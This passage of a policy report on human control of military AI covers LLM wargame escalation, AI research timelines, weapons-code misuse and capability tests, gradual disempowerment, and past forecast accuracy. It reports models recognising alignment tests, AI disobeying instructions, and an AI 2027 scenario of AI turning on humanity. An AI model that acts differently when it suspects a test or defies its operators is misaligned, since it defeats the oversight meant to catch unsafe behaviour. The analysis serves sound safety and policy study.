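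The simulated teams also barely argued, and the paper calls their discussions a "farcical harmony". Whether the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In a real team, one stubborn officer can stop a plan. Newer models may argue more convincingly, but in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how strange people are.

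Whatever they had recommended, all teams learned in the second half of the game that the president had used the weapon and that it had killed Chinese militia members. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* gives a participant's account of a similar event in a Hoover Institution game. The participant's team, playing Chinese generals, was cautious with its AI weapons, but one malfunctioned and killed American soldiers. Such games can show how people react to an accident, but not how often accidents happen, because the designers need one to keep the story going.

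### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026, Payne, of King's College London, set newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

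At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Players threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes escalating a nuclear-level action further. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

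GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models and typically peaked at rung 175, a nuclear alert. With a deadline, it won six of eight and typically peaked at rung 900. Payne warns that a model can look safe in one setting and behave very differently in another. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause, and these twelve games can't separate the two effects.

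The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that chose a concession at −5 while the other chose a conventional attack lost territory. The game had no outcome in which both sides won by avoiding deaths. These rules make the refusal to concede less surprising, and a human player who only wanted to win might have refused too.

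### Is the escalation in the model or in the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report a small test that supports this suspicion. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players described their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first they set their own goals. They avoided war, even after one of the countries, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only after the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

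Panda and Reddie have a different explanation. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and little is about backing down or living with defeat, so models are trained on far more arguments for escalating. Both explanations could be partly right. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version and don't know whether the goal or the free choice of moves made the difference.

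A proposed experiment could settle the question by running one model through one scenario a few hundred times. In half the games, players would choose actions from a menu, and in the other half they would choose freely. Within each half, some players would receive a goal and others would set their own. With 200 games, each of the four combinations would have 50, enough to detect a gap of 30 percentage points most of the time.

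If escalation comes mainly from the goal the model is given, the person who writes the instructions keeps a good deal of influence after delegating, and better instructions could prevent some disasters. If it comes mainly from the model itself, the model could make a nuclear threat even when a commander's instructions are moderate.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, which measured the advice models give rather than how they play. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model.

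The 2% seems to contradict Payne's 20 games out of 21. Part of the gap comes from counting answers in one case and whole games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use:

chance of nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A rate that seems low for one piece of advice therefore adds up to an alarming risk over a long crisis. The remaining difference, from 47% to 95%, probably reflects Payne's rules and how each side responds to the other. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

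The models' advice on the benchmark was also unstable. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might reverse the advice, and someone who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until it came up.

### From the game to a real war

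Small changes in a prompt can alter a result. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31% of crisis answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an effect that is harder to explain, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

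In November, Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, ran an informal test that varied only the countries' names. The model could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and never when it played China against the United States. The larger Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, so a result for one model may not apply even to another from the same company and generation.

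Results also go out of date quickly. Fitoussi's test came nine months after Payne's paper, and by then Sonnet had gone from version 4 to version 5.5. A military version with its own instructions, documents and tools might also behave differently. The findings most likely to last are about method, such as the need to repeat every question and to test with and without a deadline.

Nobody dies in a wargame, which affects how both people and machines play. League and Dawson note that games push players toward action, since doing nothing is dull. But people can still feel some of the weight of their decisions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, describes how confronting the consequences of nuclear weapons affected the players well beyond the game. A language model can write about horror, but there is little reason to assume that horror restrains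 it as it might a person. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their scenarios, so it isn't clear whether their models are more aggressive than officers would be.

Games can also influence the behaviour they are meant to predict. Bareis and Bächle argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that imagined conflicts create "as if" realities that shape today's debates and political decisions. A game in which the faster side wins could persuade officers that their rival will delegate, and in the race model that belief alone can make them delegate first.

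### What defenders of the games reply

Panda and Reddie accept that games between models reveal something about the models, but not about how people would fight. League and Dawson reply that learning about the models is worthwhile if governments are going to take advice from them. They would judge AI players against human players, who also have biases, rather than against perfection. AI players can also complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to complete dozens.

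That speed is a real advantage in the search for rare failures. Suppose a model ignores an order to stand down in one crisis out of 100:

chance of seeing it at least once in 300 games: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of seeing it at least once in 21 games: 1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

Expert panels and trend lines would probably not reveal such a failure. One clear case proves that it can happen, and engineers can then look for the cause. But 300 games without a failure are weaker evidence of safety, because a different scenario or language might still trigger one. League and Dawson compare running more games with the same model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, since repetition doesn't correct the model's biases.

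Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly supports using open-ended games to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions, but opposes letting games that rely on language models inform military planning without an auditable case that they are safe to use. One of Matlin's worries is that the way an AI umpire describes events can cause escalation. In the games by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote the consequences that every country then reacted to.

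The most useful game for studying human control would return to human players. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to test whether a model's tendencies change what people decide. Such a game could give a team of officers an AI adviser, a deadline, and a switch that lets their weapons fire without approval. Researchers could make some of the advice wrong and record how often the officers reject it, how long they take, and what leads them to flip the switch.

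## Scenarios with general-purpose AI

Most wargames cover a few days of a crisis, with technology that the designers fixed in advance. A forecast of human control in 2035 or 2040 has to allow for technology that keeps changing, and general-purpose AI could change almost every job in an army. Researchers who look that far ahead often write scenarios, which are consistent accounts of how the future might unfold. They pick the uncertain factors that matter most, called drivers, and combine different outcomes of each. Then they describe what would follow from each combination and list early signs that would show which scenario is happening.

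In 2021 the European Defence Agency commissioned fourteen experts, from fields including ethics, biotechnology and science fiction, to imagine the world after 2040. *Welcome to The Futures* (Latty, Wendling and colleagues, 2021) describes eight futures, four of which can be sorted by just two drivers.

| | Armies respect the laws of war | Armies do not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains a decisive lead in AI weapons | *TechUtopia*: benign powers quickly subdue aggressors | *No free will*: an unscrupulous power watches everyone and can stop any unauthorised movement |
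| Nobody gains a decisive lead | *Business as usual?*: a treaty on autonomous weapons holds, and machines try to disable soldiers rather than kill them | *Future Corp.*: many states and armed groups own AI weapons, and respect for the law declines |

Arranging the experts' futures in a grid, which they didn't do themselves, shows a gap in their reasoning. No country dominates in either future in the bottom row, but this leads armies to obey the law in one and to compete harder and obey it less in the other. The clearest difference is that armed groups own the weapons in *Future Corp.*, so an early sign to watch would be how fast AI weapons reach groups that sign no treaties.

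The agency wanted to stimulate discussion and attached no probabilities. Readers tend to supply their own, which are usually too high because detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### How soon AI could do AI research

The most disputed factor at present is how soon AI will be able to do AI research by itself, since progress could then speed up sharply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating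 AI", which is better than leading human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect the first milestone in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of the second before 2028. Both forecasts assume that developers don't deliberately slow down by much.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, which fits METR's figures if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale:

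central estimate: 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

low and high ends: 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2 and 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4

They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing and judging research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
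| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, namely METR's estimate and AI developers' reports about their own work. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates are too early. Even for its most aggressive forecaster, the group's own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%, and the authors haven't determined why the model was wrong.

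The forecasts have also moved a lot. In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but less than three months later he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely. An army can't rewrite its weapons plans every quarter to follow such revisions, even when strong evidence justifies them.

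Other forecasters have moved in the same direction but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that people use the word "timelines" for different events, including the development of a capability, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. For armed systems, the physical effects could come years after the capability is developed.

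### Why adoption could take decades

The case for a long delay comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later steps depend on people and usually take decades. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put only slightly riskier versions on the road at each stage.

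Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI after adopting it. They argue that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that where one does, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people run the whole system. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. A ship's air-defence gun fits this picture fairly well, at least when the crew has time to stop it.

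They have since taken faster progress into account. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and want to measure progress toward self-improvement. When they had agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Naam (2026) is also sceptical of rapid self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

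Armies may be an exception, and Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside because of its "unique dynamics". Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, explains in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* why the pressures that usually slow the adoption of AI might not slow armies. A hospital that adopts a bad program faces lawsuits, while much of the harm from a bad targeting program falls on civilians in another country. Secrecy hides mistakes from outsiders, and commanders fear falling behind an enemy. Sullivan cites the Pentagon's AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Under the same strategy, exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI can have their funding reviewed.

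Sullivan is probably right about software, and Narayanan and Kapoor about hardware. Sullivan's American evidence mostly concerns software, such as the AI tools the Pentagon has given to millions of staff. The missed targets for unmanned vehicles and Replicator's slow deliveries fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account much better. General-purpose AI will therefore probably change headquarters well before it changes the average infantry unit.

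In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that there is a useful middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's. That is a good reason to write separate scenarios instead of averaging the dates.

| | Armies adopt new AI slowly | Armies adopt new AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own research by 2028 | Companies hold far stronger models than any army uses. Sign: armies still test a model for a year before using it. | Commanders rely on models that nobody has had time to test. Sign: armies replace models every few weeks and waive reviews. |
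| It does so much later, or never | Operators and inspectors adapt as software improves. Sign: armies set minimum staffing for each system and keep to it. | Today's decision-support systems spread to every headquarters. Sign: targets per analyst rise although the models barely improve. |

In the top row, it would be hard to make rules fast enough. Even the latest date from the AI Futures Project's methods, mid-2028, is before the Geneva experts' deadline for a text on autonomous weapons.

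### AI that writes weapon software

General-purpose AI can affect weapons most directly by writing their code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including work on conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists three weapons cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Russian cases included freelance developers working on an autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones. The group in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

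In another case, an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. The group used AI throughout its operations. One side's drone software can therefore soon help the other, even if the drones never leave the factory.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tested whether its models could write code to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The drone had a camera but no satellite navigation, and a box on the first video frame marked the vehicle. Each trial had twelve launches, and after each launch the model saw the flight data and could revise its code. The researchers ran five trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches per model.

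| Share of launches that hit | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle in bright colours | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The scores include early attempts, so Opus 5's programs may have nearly always worked by the end even though it scored 80%. Code that missed twice and then hit ten times, for example, would score 83%. But no model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys, all defenses an enemy would use. Kimi K3, from a Chinese developer, was far behind the best models, but anyone can download it and run it without a company watching for misuse.

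The weakest step in this route to reduced control is the assumption that a lack of skilled programmers is the main constraint on weapon makers. Anthropic acknowledges that simulation can't replace hardware tests and that materials and factories remain a constraint, and the failed rocket in Yemen supports this. The best counterargument is that real groups already found the models useful enough to use, and that small drones need much less manufacturing than missiles. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, says models have become better at drone and missile software within a year, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

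A weapon's code can improve without taking any decision away from a person. In Anthropic's test, for example, the target was already marked, much as a Ukrainian pilot marks one. Control would weaken if groups with no reviewers or lawyers could build weapons that choose targets, or if software changed faster than an army could review it. The American directive requires a new review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially. If AI rewrites a drone's software every week, the Pentagon will have to review it just as often, limit the changes, or interpret "substantially" more loosely.

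### AI that plans and commands

General-purpose AI could also take over staff work while people keep the formal decision. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that a ban on autonomous weapons gives little guidance here, since much military AI works by shaping how people interpret information and rank options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the Pentagon's plan for joint command, which divides the work into sensing, making sense and acting. AI's main role is in the second step. The plan is also meant to include nuclear command and communications.

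Smaller states can follow without training their own models because, according to a paper from the Belfer Center, they can license models from private companies.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows why checking this work may be hard. Models read invented social media posts and had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person and whether that person was of interest. A typical case ran to about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview delivered its assessment in about 11 minutes:

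reading time per hour of model output: (60 ÷ 11) × 2.5 ≈ 14 hours

An army would therefore need about fourteen people to read everything one copy of the model had read. In practice, a reviewer would read the model's summary and perhaps a few posts. The reviewer would have the authority to refuse but would depend on the model for the information needed to decide whether to do so.

Commanders don't have to act on unchecked work. They can wait, demand the original evidence, or check a random sample. The tests are also weak evidence of battlefield performance. In locating photographs, for example, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for champion players of a similar game. That is impressive, but still far too inaccurate for aiming a weapon.

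Someone who fears this route could reply that a model can influence a decision before a human gives final approval. If a model evaluates forty plans and shows the commander three, the commander may choose freely among them and never learn that one of the rejected plans would have spared a village. Random checks of proposed targets wouldn't reveal this, so an army would have to keep the rejected plans and have people review some of them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more generally that AI models used in defence should meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems.

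### Displacing people step by step

Control can also decline without any single decision to give it up. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" argue that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions will need people less and respond less to what they want. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarise a 2025 paper by Kulveit and co-authors in which people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

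Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and parts whose goals are compatible. People can lose any of these without an AI gaining control of anything, and well before AI is superintelligent. For example, a headquarters has lost control if its planning software fails in a crisis and nobody there can still plan by hand.

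Staff turnover can produce that situation quietly. If a tenth of the officers who have planned operations without AI leave each year, and their successors only learn to plan with it, then:

share remaining after 7 years: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

share remaining after 15 years: 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%

Commanders would still be able to order the software switched off, but fewer and fewer could do so without too much risk. The funding reviews that Sullivan describes could speed this up, because they discourage the exercises in which staff would practise working without AI.

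Competition would push armies to adopt more AI. In a CNAS report (2021), Paul Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for military AI but warns that wide adoption could still make war faster and reduce human control over it. He later told Rodriguez that AI made up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and that the real contest is over which organisation can adopt the technology best. He thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and favours "circuit breakers".

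The argument's weakest step is the assumption that nobody will reverse course. Gradual change leaves time to notice problems, and jamming gives armies a practical reason to keep people who can work without a distant data centre. Narayanan argues that people needn't take part in every task as long as they can oversee the process at enough points, and he calls the remaining human bottleneck "a good thing". But he thinks this arrangement could fail if AI improves itself in a fully closed loop. Defenders of the argument reply that each small step can look sensible. An army that removes one slow approval a year will have few left after a decade, without anyone having decided to remove them all.

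### Force without the cooperation of many

Armies need many people, and some of them may refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. If AI does most of the work, a small group could command as much force with far fewer people. An American corps using Maven already did with 20 people targeting work that had once taken 2,000. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing an order:

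chance that all 2,000 go along: 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 in a billion

chance that all 20 go along: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Real people aren't independent. They watch one another, and large armies have carried out terrible orders. The first figure therefore greatly overstates the protection that comes from involving many people, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds worry about extreme concentration of power even among experts who expect AI to replace workers without transforming warfare. It also quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Anthropic's targeting tests support part of this concern. The company points out that the cost of analysts has protected many people more than secrecy has, and its models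 make that analysis cheap.

Holding a country with machines is harder than finding opponents. Drones need fuel, spare parts and repairs, and mechanics can strike. A few people who rebelled could also lose to a much larger army with its own AI. These objections are strong today, but they weaken as robots take over maintenance. A group that seizes power may also need loyal machines only for the first few days.

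Defining human control as people's ability to direct and stop a use of force leaves open which people have that ability. On this route, the small group at the top would have more control than any general before them, while soldiers, courts and citizens would have less. A forecast that "humans" will remain in control of weapons in 2040 could therefore be correct in a dictatorship run by twenty people. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is relative to who has it and at what level.

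### Whether the AI follows its instructions

All four routes are possible even if the AI does exactly as it is told. Forecasts are hard to interpret when they don't separate these routes from the risk that the AI disobeys. A planning model that disobeys would be dangerous even in a well-staffed headquarters, and an obedient one would be dangerous if a small group planning a coup controlled it.

Developers look for disobedience mainly by testing models, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Chin and colleagues note that Meta now lists recognising evaluations as a capability that could contribute to a loss of control.

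Suppose an army runs 1,000 simulated missions and the model never disobeys. If all the runs count, the true rate of disobedience is probably below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, and the army counts only the other 40:

upper limit (95% confidence): 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

An AI model that suspects it is in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and if it is equally suspicious during a real war, it might behave just as well there. But exercises usually differ from wars in ways a model could detect, such as invented place names or overly tidy radio traffic. Testers could learn whether suspicion matters by making some exercises much more realistic than others and comparing the results.

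### What the published scenarios assume

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, combines several of these routes with a disobedient AI. In one of its two endings, the United States and China rapidly build robots and weapons because each fears the other, and both rely on AI to direct the work. The AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors. The attack reveals that human operators have already been irrelevant for some time.

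*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. In November, their group calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be true, because progress can start late and then accelerate faster. Neither result is evidence about factories or armed robots.

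RAND's *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, is more a list of problems than a story. The five problems it links to AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people do, are decisive new weapons, shifts in national power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability between states. Amadori and colleagues cite this paper and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* for examples such as huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. For the British government, RAND Europe (2025) worked on a broader framework that maps opportunities as well as risks, from peacetime cooperation to nuclear war.

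| Work | Premises | Weakest step | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI soon automates AI research, and fear of a rival leads governments to give AI factories and weapons | Going from better software to armies of robots within a few years | AI that designs and runs factories could make past production rates a poor guide |
| RAND's five problems | AGI may arrive soon, and governments can't tell which danger will come first | Nearly any future fits at least one problem, so events can't refute the list | Planners need to prepare for several futures and don't need a single prediction |
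| Chin and colleagues | Control means achieving one's goals, and AI can disrupt this without taking over | The definition is so broad that many losses of control have nothing to do with AI | Naming who loses control, and of what, narrows it enough to check |
| *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* | Nuclear agreements reduced danger and can guide agreements on AI | Inspectors can't examine a model's intentions as they can count missiles | Research on verification can start now, along with exchanges of information between states |

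The last row depends on a comparison with real inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up one type of missile but could keep another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can similarly check a drone's software, and two identical drones may differ only in whether the code requires a person's approval. Nuclear arms control is also a less encouraging precedent than it was, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

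Amadori and colleagues identify another key disagreement, between those who expect AI to give one country dominance and those who expect it to cause human extinction. Both groups think AI will soon be able to automate research and produce overwhelming weapons, but they disagree about whether its developers will be able to control it. Evidence for faster AI progress, including METR's estimate, makes both scenarios more likely but doesn't show which one to expect.

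### How better AI could strengthen control

Better AI could also give people more of the information and time they need to control armed systems. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. An AI system could search old video for signs that a building is a school, point out that two reports come from the same informant, or tell a commander that a target has moved since someone approved it. In *Business as usual?*, the European experts also imagined AI-enhanced detection good enough to verify that countries weren't rebuilding nuclear weapons.

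One model can also check another's work. If a targeting program makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong, a second program that catches 80% of the errors leaves 10. But if both programs learned from the same data and tend to miss the same errors, the second might catch only 20% and leave 40. To get the benefit, an army would need to buy the second program from a different source and keep measuring how many deliberately planted errors it finds.

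This is a strong case about what AI can do, but a weaker forecast of how armies will use it. If AI cuts an analyst's work on a target from three hours to one, the army can have the analyst spend the other two hours looking for reasons not to strike, or it can ask for three times as many targets. In Gaza, the Israeli army used its software to find many more targets.

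## How accurate past forecasts of military technology and autonomy were

One study found that predictions made in the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 were 76% accurate. Another study, of technology forecasts in general, found that only 14% of those looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap comes from what each study counted as a success, and neither figure measures how well people forecast human control over armed systems.

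### Eighty-one predictions about 2020

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many American writers described what war would look like in 2020. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 of their predictions from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. It leaves out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and predictions too vague or too secret to judge from public sources.

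Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between. They could skip predictions outside their fields, so each prediction received between 4 and 10 scores, 637 in total. When the scores differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing score rather than the average, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. The mean for all 81 predictions was 0.76.

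| Category | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The top three categories, which concern information, averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, while the other four, which concern physical effects, averaged 0.65 over 43. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.004, or 0.035 if half-right predictions count as wrong).

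The lowest score partly reflects disagreement among the forecasters. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. Two other statements conflict in the same way about lasers. At most one statement in each pair can be entirely true, and the category has only nine statements. Even if one statement in each pair and all five others had come true, the category would have scored about 0.78.

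### What counted as correct

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, a finished system had passed its tests (TRL 8) in any technologically developed country, a company was selling it, or a force was using it, even experimentally. They ignored how widely armies had adopted it because that depends on wars and politics, which in their view "deserve to be forecasted separately". Their score of 0.76 therefore covers only capability forecasts, whereas the Hamburg panel mixed capability with fielding. For example, at least six of the ten assessors gave full marks to the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, although the Pentagon badly missed its target for unmanned ground vehicles.

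Counting success in any country also raises the score. Suppose five countries each have an independent 25% chance of developing a technology in time:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

A planner in one of those countries who took 76% as the chance for their own army would be overestimating it threefold.

The original writers often hedged, but Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "X is possible if research on Z goes well" into "X will be available". This made scoring easier and removed any record of the writers' confidence. Suppose one forecaster gives ten technologies a 60% chance each, another calls all ten certain, and six arrive. Both score 0.6 under this method, although the first was perfectly calibrated and the second was badly overconfident.

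A score of 0.76 is also hard to judge without knowing what a guesser would have scored. One of the 81 predictions was that soldiers would widely use computers on the battlefield, which already seemed very likely in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti cite a study of mental health care with a clearer baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18 (72%). Someone tossing a coin would average 9, and would get 13 or more about 5% of the time.

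The military forecasts scored even higher on looser measures. About 81% were at least half right, and 89% identified areas where research had advanced and was still active. A forecast could meet this last standard even if no one ever built the weapon it predicted, as long as research on it was still funded and making progress.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated the result for NATO as "76% or better" and recommended long-term forecasts for managing military research. Such forecasts suit that purpose reasonably well, since a research manager mainly needs to know what engineers will be able to build. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, goes further, arguing that forecasters should have seen in the 1990s that the technology for the Army's Future Combat Systems was decades away.

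At least one forecaster, O'Hanlon, came close. He predicted that tanks would be no lighter in 2020, while the Army's own project predicted ground vehicles made of lightweight materials, with much more speed and firepower. The Army had a sceptical forecast available, but it would have had to know in advance which forecaster to believe, and an average over five sources doesn't help identify the right one.

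### How another study got 14%

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter timing rule. As Kott and Perconti describe it, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-term forecasts.

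For a prediction made in 1995 about 2020, the period is 25 years and the margin is 7.5 years, so the event has to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A technology that arrived in 2005 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's. An invented set of ten such predictions shows how much difference this can make:

| What happened | Correct if available by 2020 | Correct if within 30% |
|---|---|---|
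| Six technologies arrived between 1998 and 2011 | 6 | 0 |
| One arrived in 2016 | 1 | 1 |
| One arrived in 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| Two never arrived | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

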